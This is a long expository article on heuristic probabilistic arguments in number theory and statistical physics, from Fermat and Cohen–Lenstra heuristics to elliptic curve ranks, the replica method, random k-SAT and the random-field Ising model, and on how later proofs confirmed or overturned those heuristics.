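The twin prime conjecture is still unproved, but mathematicians have proved weaker versions of it. In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million. James Maynard soon reduced this bound to 600, and a collaboration called Polymath reduced it to 246. *Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) lowered it to 240, the first improvement in over a decade.

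The proofs depend on how evenly the primes up to x are spread among the possible remainders on division by q. Stadlmann combined a standard theorem on this, which works on average for q up to about √x, with newer results for q with only small prime factors. The gain was small, but theHigherGeometer noted that the main novelty was the technique. Axiom soon announced a bound of 212, and Anthropic followed with 188. Han reports that OpenAI's model had independently reached 240 in August, before it reached 186 and 182.

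A proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis would not bring the twin prime conjecture much closer. It would show that the primes up to x are spread evenly among the possible remainders mod q for each q up to about √x, but the methods used to bound prime gaps already had that on average. To get the gap down to 6, mathematicians would need a stronger assumption, the generalized Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, which covers q nearly as large as x. The Cramér model predicts an even spread for still larger q, up to x divided by a power of log x. John Friedlander and Granville used Maier's idea to disprove that prediction, so any such conjecture has to stop short of it. Even with the Elliott–Halberstam assumption, these methods could not get below 6, because they cannot distinguish numbers with an even number of prime factors from those with an odd number.

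## Counting arguments in algebra: equations, class groups and elliptic curves

A counting argument estimates how many solutions an equation has by multiplying the number of candidates by the chance that each one works. One expects infinitely many solutions if the total over all candidates is infinite, and none if it is far below 1. Like the Cramér model, the method treats fixed facts as random. Algebra is a hard test for this method because the solutions of an equation often have exact relations to each other.

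### Fermat's last theorem

Fermat's last theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Long before Wiles proved it, Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam published a counting argument that makes most of it look likely. Christiano and colleagues work through a version of it:

1. Fix a, and suppose that b is no larger than a. Then aⁿ + bⁿ lies between aⁿ and 2aⁿ, a range of aⁿ numbers.
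2. Exactly a numbers in this range have the form aⁿ + bⁿ, one for each b.
3. About (2^(1/n) − 1) × a numbers in the range are nth powers.
4. If the two kinds of number are unrelated, the expected number that are both is the product of the two counts divided by aⁿ, or about (2^(1/n) − 1)/a^(n−2).

For n = 4 this is about 0.19/a², which shrinks so fast that the sum over all a is small. For n = 3 it is about 0.26/a, and the sum over all a grows without limit, though very slowly.

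| n | Estimated chance of at least one solution | Actual solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Infinitely many |
| 3 | 100% | None |
| 4 | 2.8% | None |
| 5 | 0.14% | None |
| 6 and above, combined | 0.005% | None |

Accounting for more of the known structure changes the estimate for n = 4 only slightly. The smallest a that could give a solution is 6. The only fourth power in its range is 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 6⁴ = 1,105 is not a fourth power, so the estimate falls to 2.3%. Multiplying a solution by a constant gives another solution, so we need only count solutions without a common factor, which lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Fourth powers are more common near the bottom of each range, which raises it to 1.7%, and they leave only the remainders 0 and 1 on division by 5, which raises it to 2.2%. Checking a modest number of further cases leaves a 99.99% chance that there are no solutions for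 any n above 3.

For n = 3, the argument gives probability 1 to a solution existing in positive whole numbers, although there is none. It wrongly treats each value of a as an independent chance of finding one. Given one solution of a³ + b³ = c³, an algebraic formula produces another whose numbers have about nine times as many digits. Christiano and colleagues add that, on closer analysis, every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Mathematicians knew this centuries before Wiles's proof, but it is much harder to notice than the fact that multiplying a solution by a constant gives another.

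### Euler's conjecture

In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that an nth power is never the sum of fewer than n positive nth powers, if there is more than one of them. For n = 3 this is Fermat's last theorem for cubes. For n = 4 it implies that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no positive integer solutions.

Here the counting argument disagrees with Euler. There are roughly N³ ways to choose a, b and c of size about N, and a number of size N⁴ is a fourth power with probability of roughly 1/N³. Each doubling of N should therefore add about the same small number of solutions, which makes them very sparse but infinite in number. In 1988 Noam Elkies proved that there are infinitely many. The smallest, which Roger Frye found by computer, is

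95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

Euler was also wrong for n = 5, since 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Anyone who searched for fourth powers by hand would have agreed with Euler, because the smallest solution is so large. The failed search was weak evidence, since the heuristic predicted few small solutions. A failed search was also weak evidence for a³ + b³ = c³, where the expected number of solutions also grows very slowly, but that equation does have no solutions in positive integers. The expected count alone cannot distinguish these two cases. Christiano and colleagues consider the cubic case unusual and think that a naive estimate of very few solutions is typically correct.

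### Class groups

Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way. This can fail in larger number systems. Among the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are integers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be broken down further. The class group is a finite group that measures how far unique factorisation fails. Its size, the class number, is 1 when factorisation is unique, and for this system it is 2.

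Adding the square root of a negative number such as −5 to the fractions gives an imaginary quadratic field. Tables of these fields showed that 3 divides the class number noticeably more than a third of the time. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra explained this with the simple assumption that a group appears with a frequency inversely proportional to its number of symmetries (rearrangements of its elements that preserve its structure).

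For the 3-part of the class group, made up of the elements whose order is a power of 3, the assumption gives these frequencies:

| 3-part | Symmetries | Predicted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 56.0% |
| Cyclic of order 3 | 2 | 28.0% |
| Cyclic of order 9 | 6 | 9.3% |
| Two copies of the cyclic group of order 3 | 48 | 1.2% |

The class number is divisible by 3 whenever the 3-part is not trivial, so this should happen for 43.99% of imaginary quadratic fields.

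Random matrices give the same figure. *A heuristic for boundedness of ranks of elliptic curves* (Park, Poonen and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of this argument by Eduardo Friedman and Lawrence Washington. We can specify a group by listing n generators and n relations between them, and the relations form an n × n matrix. The group's 3-part is trivial exactly when the matrix's columns are independent modulo 3. In a random matrix, the first column is non-zero modulo 3 with probability 1 − 1/3ⁿ, the second is not a multiple of the first with probability 1 − 1/3ⁿ⁻¹, and so on, down to 1 − 1/3 for the last. As n grows, the product of these probabilities approaches 0.5601. Akshay Venkatesh and Jordan Ellenberg observed that the arithmetic of each imaginary quadratic field supplies a natural matrix of this kind, so the only assumption is that this matrix behaves like a random one.

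Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had already proved in 1971 that, on average, two elements of the class group have a cube equal to the identity, which fits this model. Each field has one such element if 3 does not divide its class number and at least three if it does, so 3 can divide the class number of at most half of these fields. The theorem is consistent with the 43.99% figure but does not imply it.

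Cohen and Lenstra left out the prime 2 because Carl Friedrich Gauss had shown that the primes dividing a field's discriminant, a whole number attached to the field, determine some of the 2-part of its class group. Frank Gerth later proposed applying the heuristic to the rest of the 2-part. In 2017 Alexander Smith announced a proof that Gerth's version is correct for imaginary quadratic fields. This is a strong success for the heuristic because Gerth had predicted a whole distribution, not just an average, decades earlier.

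### Where the class group heuristic failed

Cohen and Jacques Martinet extended the heuristic to many other kinds of field, and this more general version had two problems.

Gunter Malle reported the first in 2008, after computing many class groups. For a prime p, the observed frequencies disagreed with the prediction when the starting field contained the pth roots of unity, the numbers whose pth power is 1. Similar random models for curves over finite fields suggest that this happens because the matrix has to respect an extra structure called a pairing, which normally doesn't affect the limiting frequencies but changes them when these roots are present. Malle proposed new frequencies to fit the data, and Michael Lipnowski, Will Sawin and Jacob Tsimerman later built pairings into the random model.

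Alex Bartel and Lenstra himself disproved the general version in 2020. One of their arguments concerns cyclic quartic fields, which have degree 4 and a cyclic group of four symmetries. Each contains one real quadratic field. In a list of these quartic fields ordered by discriminant, a fixed share contain √5, another share contain √2, and so on. The heuristic assumes that the class groups of the quadratic subfields vary as if at random, and it predicts that 3 divides the subfield's class number about 16% of the time. The true share is far lower, because a few small subfields recur throughout the list and the first real quadratic field with a class number divisible by 3 is the one containing √229.

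Listing the fields by the product of the primes that divide the discriminant avoids the problem, because no single subfield then appears in a fixed share of the fields. Bartel and Lenstra included this kind of correction in a new conjecture. The error came more from how the groups were sampled than from the model of the groups, and it would have been easy to overlook in a table of averages.

### Counting number fields

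Malle had also made a conjecture about how many number fields there are. Adding a root of a polynomial to the fractions produces a number field, and the field's Galois group describes the symmetries among the polynomial's roots. In the early 2000s Malle conjectured that the number of fields with a given degree, a given Galois group and a discriminant of size at most X grows like

c × X^a × (log X)^(b−1)

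where one can calculate a and b from the group. A counting argument supports the formula. One counts the ways in which each prime can divide the discriminant and treats different primes as independent.

In 2005 Jürgen Klüners found a counterexample among fields of degree 6 whose Galois group has 18 elements. The formula gives a = 1/2 and b = 1, so the count should grow like √X. Klüners proved that it grows at least as fast as √X × log X. The formula treats two types of symmetry as one because the rational numbers do not contain the complex cube roots of 1. But some of the degree 6 fields contain them, and for those the two types count separately, which adds a factor of log X.

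The conjecture therefore had the right power of X but the wrong power of log X. Seyfi Türkelli proposed a correction that accounts for roots of unity in subfields. In 2025 Jiuya Wang found counterexamples to the corrected version and proposed another correction. Mathematicians knew that roots of unity had caused the original failure, but the first correction still missed some of their effects.

### Apollonian circle packings

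An Apollonian circle packing starts with four circles that all touch each other. We fill each gap with a circle that touches its three neighbours, then keep filling the new gaps forever. The curvature of a circle is 1 divided by its radius, with a minus sign for a circle that encloses the others. If the first four curvatures a, b, c and d are integers, then so are all the rest, because the other circle that touches the last three has curvature 2(b + c + d) − a. Starting from −3, 5, 8 and 8, this rule first produces 12, 21 and 45.

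In any Apollonian circle packing whose curvatures are integers with no common factor, the curvatures leave only six or eight of the 24 possible remainders when divided by 24. The local-global conjecture was that every sufficiently large number with an allowed remainder appears as a curvature. The number of circles with curvature up to N grows like N^1.31, so an allowed number near N appears about N^0.31 times on average. If the curvatures were otherwise random, a large allowed number would almost never be missing. Jean Bourgain and Alex Kontorovich proved that the share of allowed numbers up to N that are missing shrinks to zero as N grows.

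Haag, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *The local-global conjecture for Apollonian circle packings is false*, proved that infinitely many packings nevertheless miss infinitely many allowed curvatures. In the packing that starts from −3, 5, 8 and 8, no curvature is a perfect square, although the remainders allow squares such as 36 and 144. The proof uses the Kronecker symbol (b/a), which is +1 or −1 when a and b have no common factor. If a is an odd prime, the symbol is +1 exactly when b leaves the same remainder as some square on division by a. The argument has five steps:

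1. For a circle of curvature a, the symbol (b/a) is the same for every touching circle whose curvature b has no factor in common with a. Each circle therefore has its own sign.
2. In this packing, quadratic reciprocity, a theorem of Gauss, gives (b/a) = (a/b). Two such touching circles therefore have the same sign.
3. A chain of such touching circles connects any two circles in the packing, so every circle has the same sign.
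4. The packing has touching circles of curvature 5 and 8. On division by 5, 8 leaves 3 and squares leave only 0, 1 or 4. The sign is therefore −1.
5. A circle whose curvature is a perfect square would have sign +1, so no such circle exists.

The obstruction is easy to miss in a computation. Only about 17,000 of this packing's 2.5 billion allowed numbers up to 10 billion are squares. Other allowed numbers are also missing for no apparent reason, so the missing squares do not stand out. The researchers first noticed the obstruction while working on another problem, when they saw that curvatures of the form 24m² never appeared in the same packing as curvatures of the form 8n² where n is not a multiple of 3.

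Elena Fuchs had already proved that the list of remainders was complete, so checking more remainders could not have exposed the error. The missing squares come from reciprocity, which connects the remainders of a modulo b with those of b modulo a. An estimate can therefore account fully for one kind of correlation and still fail because of another.

Haag and colleagues found that the conjecture fails for at least one remainder in all but two of the types of packing they distinguish. They replaced it with a weaker conjecture, which says that only finitely many allowed curvatures are missing apart from the families of squares and fourth powers that reciprocity rules out. Their computations appear to support it, up to limits between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² depending on the packing. The same type of evidence supported the original conjecture, although the researchers now know to look for reciprocity. A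 2025 follow-up, *The Local-Global Conjecture is False for Generalized Circle Packings*, extends the refutation to other packings.

### Exact relations and partial repairs

| Failed prediction | What it left out | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| a³ + b³ = c³ has infinitely many solutions | Solutions generate other solutions | Trace large solutions back to small ones |
| Class groups follow the original frequencies even with roots of unity | Pairings | Add pairings to the random model |
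| Class groups of quartic fields' subfields look random | The same subfields keep recurring | List the fields in another order |
| Malle's power of log X | Roots of unity in subfields | A first correction failed and Wang proposed another |
| Packings contain all large allowed curvatures | Reciprocity | Exclude the affected families, still a conjecture |

Most of these failures come from an exact algebraic relation, and one comes from how mathematicians listed the fields. In each case, mathematicians could add the missing structure and keep the rest of the random model. This fits ARC's claim that when a heuristic argument fails, a better one would explain the failure, but the better one can take a long time to find. Researchers had studied packings through theory and computation for two decades before anyone noticed the squares.

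### Elliptic curve ranks

Mathematicians do not yet know whether such a relation is missing for elliptic curves. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, and its rational points are those whose coordinates are both fractions. A line through two rational points meets the curve in a third, so a few points can generate infinitely many. The rank is the number of independent points needed to generate the rest, not counting points that generate only finitely many others. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many rational points. Dividing a³ + b³ = c³ by c³ gives an equation for one such curve.

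Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. *Elliptic curve rank growth in multi-quadratic extensions* (Costa and Lozano-Robledo, 2026) still listed the question as open in October 2026.

Opinion on whether ranks have a limit has changed more than once. In 1950 André Néron thought a limit was probable. From the mid-1960s most experts expected no limit, partly because people kept finding curves of higher rank, and partly because ranks are unlimited in a related setting where polynomials over a finite field replace whole numbers. The 2016 paper then moved opinion back towards a limit.

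Park and colleagues model each curve with a random alternating matrix, a square matrix of whole numbers that changes sign when reflected across its diagonal. The number of independent directions that the matrix sends to zero represents the curve's rank. They choose the sizes of the matrix and its entries so that the average size of the curves' Shafarevich–Tate groups agrees with existing theorems and conjectures. In the model, half of all curves have rank 0 and half have rank 1, while the share with higher rank tends to 0%, as earlier conjectures had suggested.

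The limit comes from estimating how many curves of height up to H have rank at least r, where height measures the size of A and B. There are about H^(20/24) curves of height up to H, and in the model a curve of height about H has rank at least r with probability about H^(−(r−1)/24). The expected number of such curves is the product, about H^((21−r)/24). This grows with H when r is below 21 but shrinks when r is above 21, and the expected total over all heights is then finite. The model therefore predicts that only finitely many curves have rank above 21.

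An unrelated argument by Andrew Granville, which counts whole-number solutions, also leads to 21, and the agreement is stronger evidence than either argument alone. But a third argument, by Karl Rubin and Alice Silverberg, implied that the ranks in certain families are at most 8, and known curves already contradicted this.

Class groups come with a natural matrix, but Park and colleagues know of no natural alternating matrix in the arithmetic of an elliptic curve. They chose the model because it was the simplest that fitted. They warn that special families of curves may behave differently for arithmetic reasons, and they report Elkies's objection that the prediction will not be convincing until the model can account for such families.

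### The record and what it shows

The highest known rank of an elliptic curve is at least 32. *Rank ≥ 32*, a page on Andrej Dujella's record site (2026), credits the curve to Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li and lists its 32 independent points. Costa and Lozano-Robledo report that the rank is exactly 32, assuming the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and a form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that goes beyond the one proved in November 2026.

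Elkies raised the record rank to 28 in 2006, and he and Klagsbrun raised it to 29 in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*, Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell then used an internal version of Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and 31, posted on 20 and 23 August 2026. Bischoff (2026), in *Anthropic's AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*, describes their prompt as relatively simple.

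None of these curves contradicts the model, which allows finitely many exceptions above rank 21. Park and colleagues already knew of the curve of rank at least 28 when they made their prediction. An infinite family of curves with rank 22 or more would refute it, but the best known infinite family has rank at least 19. Elkies (2026) writes in *An elliptic K3 surface X/Q(t) with Mordell–Weil rank 17, I* that, as far as he knows, no one has improved on this result since he announced it in 2006.

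The exceptions suggest that the model leaves something out. The record curve has a height above 10²⁰⁰, where the formula predicts fewer than 10⁻⁹⁰ curves of rank 32 or more. The formula leaves some slowly changing factors unspecified, but a gap this large suggests special families more than luck. Searchers rely on such families. Elkies sliced a surface into infinitely many curves, nearly all with rank at least 17. For the 2006 record, he screened millions of these curves for signs of higher rank (Quanta Magazine, 2024). He and Klagsbrun returned to the same surface for the 2024 record.

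As far as Elkies knows, every curve of rank above 24 found before the summer of 2026 came from that one surface. He checked that Alpöge and Howell's curves do not come from it. High ranks are therefore not peculiar to one surface, which strengthens his objection to the model. But the new curves do not show that any family contains infinitely many curves of rank above 21.

Mathematicians are still far from a proof on either side of the question. Elkies's family shows that infinitely many curves have rank at least 19, but not their exact ranks. In a July 2026 talk, *Elliptic curves of rank one*, Koymans (2026) noted that until recently 0 and 1 were the only exact ranks proved to occur infinitely often.

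## Statistical physics: derivations later checked by proof

We don't yet know whether the random matrix model of elliptic curves is right. Statistical physics has more settled cases, because mathematicians have spent decades trying to prove results that physicists derived by assuming that molecules, magnetic atoms or constraints are independent.

### Molecular chaos

In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann proposed an equation for how the positions and velocities of the molecules in a thin gas change over time. To write it down, he assumed that molecules with velocity v hit molecules with velocity w at a rate proportional to the number of the first times the number of the second. This presumes that the velocities of two molecules about to collide are independent, an assumption physicists call molecular chaos. Boltzmann deduced from his equation that the entropy of a gas, a measure of its disorder, rises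 until the gas reaches equilibrium.

Josef Loschmidt objected in 1876 that Newton's laws work equally well backwards. If someone reversed the velocity of every molecule in a gas that had just spread from a corner through a room, the gas would retrace its path to the corner and its entropy would fall. Boltzmann's equation therefore cannot describe every gas that obeys Newton's laws. The reversed gas violates molecular chaos, because molecules that have just collided have correlated velocities, and after the reversal these molecules are about to collide.

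In 1975 Oscar Lanford proved that Boltzmann's equation is nevertheless right for typical gases, though only for a very short time. His theorem concerns hard spheres whose starting positions and velocities are almost independent, as Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*. The number of spheres grows while their diameter shrinks, so that the average time between one sphere's collisions stays about the same. In this limit, the share of spheres in any given range of positions and velocities approaches the value given by the equation, with probability approaching 1. States like Loschmidt's are too rare to affect the limit.

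Lanford's proof covers only a small fraction of the average time between collisions, which is about a billionth of a second in ordinary air. He wrote the correlations between spheres as an infinite series that converges only for short times.

Yu Deng, Zaher Hani and Xiao Ma removed this restriction almost fifty years later in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (2024), proving that the equation holds for as long as it has a smooth solution. In *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025), they went on to derive the equations of fluid motion from Boltzmann's equation, as David Hilbert had proposed in 1900. This required a long-time theorem, because the fluid equations emerge only when each molecule collides a great many times.

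Boltzmann's presumption of independence was thus right about typical gases, although the proof took about 150 years and still covers only hard spheres in a very thin gas. Mathematicians have proved the long-time existence of smooth solutions to Boltzmann's equation only for special cases, such as a gas that starts close to equilibrium.

### The replica method

A spin glass is a magnet in which some pairs of atoms, chosen at random, tend to point the same way and the others tend to point opposite ways. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick introduced the standard model in 1975. *An informal introduction to the Parisi formula* (Mourrat, 2024) explains it with people in place of atoms. Someone has to split N people into two groups, and each pair like or dislike each other to a random degree. If one person likes two others who dislike each other, no split suits all three. The best split has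 the lowest energy, and the problem is to find this energy per person when N is large.

Physicists calculate it from the average of log Z. Here Z is a sum over all possible splits that gives more weight to those with low energy, and the average is over the random likes and dislikes. The average of Z itself is easy to find but misleading, because a few unusual cases with an enormous Z can dominate it. The average of log Z does not have this problem, but it is very hard to calculate directly. The replica method gets around the difficulty in five steps:

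1. When n is close to 0, Zⁿ is close to 1 + n log Z. The average of log Z is therefore the limit of (average of Zⁿ − 1)/n as n goes to 0.
2. When n is a whole number, Zⁿ is a sum over n copies of the system, called replicas, that share the same likes and dislikes. Physicists can average this sum.
3. The averaging links the replicas. For large N, the result depends only on how similar each pair of replicas is, and one set of similarities dominates.
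4. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick assumed that all pairs of replicas are equally similar, which leaves a single number to solve for.
5. They then let n go to 0, as if the formula they had found for whole numbers held for every n.

The last step has no justification. For example, adding sin(πn) to a function doesn't change its values at whole numbers, but it does change its slope at 0, which is what the method uses. The number of pairs of replicas, n(n − 1)/2, is also negative when n is between 0 and 1, and physicists then have to replace a maximum with a minimum to get a sensible answer. *Introduction to the SK model* (2014) calls this rule "the Parisi Axiom".

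Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's solution correctly gave the temperature at which the spin glass forms. But it gave a negative entropy at low temperatures, reaching −1/(2π) (about −0.16) per atom at absolute zero. The entropy of such a system is roughly the logarithm of the number of states it can occupy, so a negative value would mean fewer than one state. According to *Low energy excitations of vector spin glasses* (2023), the two physicists noticed this themselves and found that their simulations disagreed with the formula at those temperatures.

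They suspected that the error came from exchanging the limits of large N and small n. In 1978 J. R. L. de Almeida and David Thouless traced it to step 4 instead, showing that a solution in which all pairs of replicas are equally similar is unstable at low temperatures.

Giorgio Parisi repaired the calculation by dividing the n replicas into groups of m, with replicas more similar within a group than between groups. Everyone else had assumed that m was a whole number, but Parisi let it lie between 0 and 1, which meant, for example, dividing n replicas into 2n groups of half a replica each. Mourrat quotes Parisi's account of a referee who replied that the approach "does not make sense" but that the numbers were reasonable enough to publish. According to *The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick spin glass model in the presence of a random field* (2014), the negative entropy had caused much debate until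 Parisi's repair removed it. Repeatedly subdividing the groups raises the entropy at absolute zero to 0.

The two solutions differ much less in energy than in entropy. The first gives a lowest energy of −√(2/π), or about −0.7979 per atom. *New technique for replica symmetry breaking with application to the SK-model* (2008) calculated Parisi's value as −0.7631667, using up to 200 subdivisions. The first solution's value is therefore about 4.5% too low. Numerical searches for the best split agree with Parisi's value to about 0.01%.

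*The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026) summarises the proof, which came in stages. Francesco Guerra and Fabio Toninelli first showed that the lowest energy per atom approaches a limit, by comparing one large system with two separate smaller ones. In 2003 Guerra used a similar technique, interpolation, to prove that the limit cannot be below Parisi's value. In 2006 Michel Talagrand proved that it cannot be above it either. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's value is therefore a lower bound on the energy, but not the exact energy.

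Mathematicians also confirmed finer details of Parisi's solution. It implies that the low-energy splits form a kind of family tree, in which, among any three typical splits, the two most different pairs differ by the same amount. Dmitry Panchenko proved a version of this, and *A Constructive Proof of the Spherical Parisi Formula* (2023) notes that his result led to another proof of Parisi's formula. *The SK model is infinite step replica symmetry breaking at zero temperature* (2017) confirmed Parisi's expectation that no finite number of subdivisions is enough at absolute zero.

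These proofs reach Parisi's answer by other methods, and none of them justifies letting n go to 0. Gamarnik still describes the replica method as a heuristic.

### Predictions outside physics

Physicists later applied the replica method to problems in computer science. They also used a related technique, the cavity method, which calculates how a large system responds when one part is added. It assumes that, without the new part, that part's neighbours would be nearly independent of each other.

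One early example is the random assignment problem, in which an employer has to match n workers to n jobs at the lowest total cost. Each possible pairing has a random cost that averages 1. In the 1980s Marc Mézard and Parisi used the replica method to predict that, with exponentially distributed costs, the lowest total approaches π²/6, or about 1.645, as n grows. *The zeta(2) limit in the random assignment problem* (Aldous, 2000) proved this by solving a matching problem on an infinite tree.

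In 1998 Parisi had also guessed an exact formula for n workers and n jobs, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... + 1/n², which gives 1.25 when n is 2. Linusson and Wästlund proved it in *A Proof of Parisi's Conjecture on the Random Assignment Problem*. Chandra Nair, Balaji Prabhakar and Mayank Sharma announced a proof at the same time, according to *A proof of a conjecture of Buck, Chan and Robbins*.

A second group of predictions concerns random k-SAT. A k-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which picks k true-or-false variables and rules out one of the 2ᵏ ways to set them. As the number of random clauses grows, the formula goes from almost certainly having a solution to almost certainly having none. The threshold is the number of clauses per variable at which this changes.

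The average number of solutions gives a poor estimate of the threshold. With n variables and m clauses, this average is 2ⁿ × (1 − 1/2ᵏ)ᵐ. For k = 2, it grows with n as long as there are fewer than 2.41 clauses per variable, but Vašek Chvátal and Bruce Reed proved in 1992 that the threshold is exactly 1. Between 1 and 2.41, rare formulas with a huge number of solutions keep the average high.

Stephan Mertens, Mézard and Riccardo Zecchina used the physicists' methods to calculate thresholds for larger k. *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k* (Ding, Sly and Sun, 2014) proved that the predicted threshold is exactly right once k is large enough. For small k such as 3, nobody had even shown that the threshold settles at a fixed value as n grows. In 2026 Carenini proved this for every k, and OpenAI's model found another proof shortly afterwards.

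OpenAI's proof uses a method derived from Guerra's interpolation. A variable is frozen if it has the same value in every solution. A new clause removes all remaining solutions only if all k of its variables are frozen at the values it rules out. This is at least as likely when each clause must take all its variables from one of two separate groups as when it can use any variables. A large formula is therefore at least as likely to have a solution as two separate smaller ones with the same total size. The argument shows that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, so the physicists' numbers for small k remain unproved.

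The third problem, the binary perceptron, is a simple model of a neural network with N weights, each +1 or −1. The network stores a random pattern if the weighted sum of the pattern's entries is not negative. Each pattern rules out half of all settings of the weights, so after M patterns an average of 2ᴺ/2ᴹ settings remain. The capacity, the largest possible M/N, is therefore at most 1.

In 1989, with the lesson of the spin glass available, Werner Krauth and Mézard predicted a capacity of about 0.833, the point at which the entropy of the remaining settings falls to zero. The solution with equally similar replicas continues to exist up to a higher value. *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron* (Nakajima, 2025) gives a formula for that value, which in this case yields 4/π, or about 1.27. This cannot be the capacity because it is above 1.

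*Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (Ding and Sun, 2018) proved that the capacity is at least the predicted value, and *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) proved that it is at most that value. Both proofs assumed that certain explicit functions are never positive, which ordinary computer calculations had suggested but not proved. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) verified these conditions with interval arithmetic, which rigorously bounds every rounding error. Two estimates in an early version of Ding and Sun's paper failed this check, and Shmalo corrected them without changing the capacity.

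The table compares the predictions with bounds from simple counting.

| Problem | Bound from counting | Replica or cavity prediction | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest energy of a spin glass, per atom | At least −0.8326 | −0.7632 | Guerra 2003, Talagrand 2006 |
| Lowest total cost of an assignment | At least 1 | 1.645 | Aldous 2000 |
| k-SAT threshold for large k | At most about 0.693 × 2ᵏ | Slightly lower, with an exact formula | Ding and colleagues 2014 |
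| Capacity of the binary perceptron | At most 1 | 0.8331 | Ding and Sun 2018, Huang 2024, Shmalo 2026 |

This is a strong record, since each prediction was a specific number and came years before the proof. But the list includes only problems for which mathematicians found a workable method of proof. Gamarnik points out that interpolation fails for some others, such as dividing a sparse random network into two equal halves with as few links as possible between them. Nobody has proved that this minimum number of links, divided by the number of nodes, even approaches a limit as the network grows.

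### Landau's exponents

Ordinary magnets have no built-in randomness, yet a simpler presumption of independence gives the wrong answer for them. As a magnet warms towards its critical temperature T_c, its magnetisation m shrinks to zero like (T_c − T)^β. Lev Landau predicted the exponent β by assuming that, near T_c, the free energy is a smooth function of the magnetisation:

F = a(T − T_c)m² + bm⁴

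Below T_c, this is smallest when m² = a(T_c − T)/(2b). The magnetisation is then proportional to the square root of T_c − T, so β is 1/2 for every magnet of this kind, in any number of dimensions.

The Ising model is a grid of atoms that each point up or down, with neighbours tending to agree. Mathematical physicists solved the two-dimensional version exactly, and its β is 1/8. *Four Lectures on the Random Field Ising Model* (Rychkov, 2023) lists two of its other exact exponents, ν = 1 and η = 1/4. The standard relation β = ν(d − 2 + η)/2, where d is the number of dimensions, then gives the same value of β. At 1% below T_c, with temperature measured in units of T_c, the factor (T_c − T)^β is 0.10 with Landau's exponent and 0.56 with the exact one. As the temperature rises towards T_c, the real magnetisation therefore stays high for longer and then drops much more suddenly than Landau's theory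 predicts.

Landau's calculation replaces the surroundings of each atom with an average and ignores how neighbouring atoms fluctuate together. Near T_c, groups of aligned atoms form at every scale, so the approximation is worst where the exponent matters. The exponent ν, which describes how fast these groups grow, is 1/2 in Landau's theory, compared with 1 in two dimensions and about 0.63 in three. The approximation improves in higher dimensions, where each atom has more neighbours to average over, and above four dimensions Landau's exponents are right.

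Judged by the four grades, Landau's argument correctly predicted a transition in two and three dimensions but gave the wrong growth rate, which better constants could not have corrected.

### Dimensional reduction

The random-field Ising model adds impurities that push each atom up or down at random. In 1975 Yoseph Imry and Shang-keng Ma asked whether weak impurities destroy the magnet's order, and answered with a short estimate. Suppose that all the atoms point up, and consider flipping a region of width R in d dimensions:

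1. The flipped atoms disagree with their neighbours along the boundary, which costs energy proportional to R^(d−1).
2. The random pushes inside the region mostly cancel, like the heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. The possible gain from flipping is typically proportional to R^(d/2).
3. In three dimensions, with R = 100, the cost is about 10,000 units and the gain about 1,000 units times the strength of the impurities. Weak impurities therefore cannot break up large regions.
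4. In two dimensions, cost and gain both grow like R. A large enough magnet will contain some regions that are worth flipping, so the order disappears.

A year later, Imry, Ma and Amnon Aharony did a much more elaborate calculation using perturbation theory, which adds up a series of ever smaller corrections. To every order in the series, their calculation gave the random-field model in d dimensions the same exponents as the ordinary Ising model in d − 2 dimensions, a result physicists call dimensional reduction. In 1979 Parisi and Nicolas Sourlas explained it by a hidden symmetry of the equations, called supersymmetry.

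The two arguments contradict each other in three dimensions. Dimensional reduction relates this case to the one-dimensional Ising model, which has no magnetic order at any temperature above zero. *Lecture on Branched Polymers and Dimensional Reduction* describes several years of confusion and contradictory papers in both theory and experiment. In 1985 John Imbrie proved that the three-dimensional model is ordered at absolute zero when the impurities are weak, as Imry and Ma had argued. Jean Bricmont and Antti Kupiainen extended the proof to low temperatures in 1988, and Michael Aizenman and Jan Wehr proved in 1990 that order disappears in two dimensions.

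The crude estimate was right, even though the argument it contradicted had support from every order of perturbation theory. That support was weaker than it looked, because the whole derivation of supersymmetry relied on one approximation, which kept only the terms that dominate near six dimensions. Parisi himself later cautioned that the argument was good near six dimensions but that the neglected terms could become important near four.

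Simulations suggest that the reduction holds, at least approximately, in five dimensions but fails in four. In five dimensions the random-field model has ν of about 0.626, close to the ordinary model's 0.630 in three. In four dimensions it has 0.872, while the ordinary model in two dimensions has exactly 1. Rychkov and two colleagues estimate that the reduction fails below about 4.5 dimensions. *On the breakdown of dimensional reduction and supersymmetry in random-field models* (Tarjus, Tissier and Balog, 2024) puts the change at 5.11 ± 0.09, which would mean that the reduction already fails slightly in five. It also argues that no expansion around six dimensions could reveal the failure.

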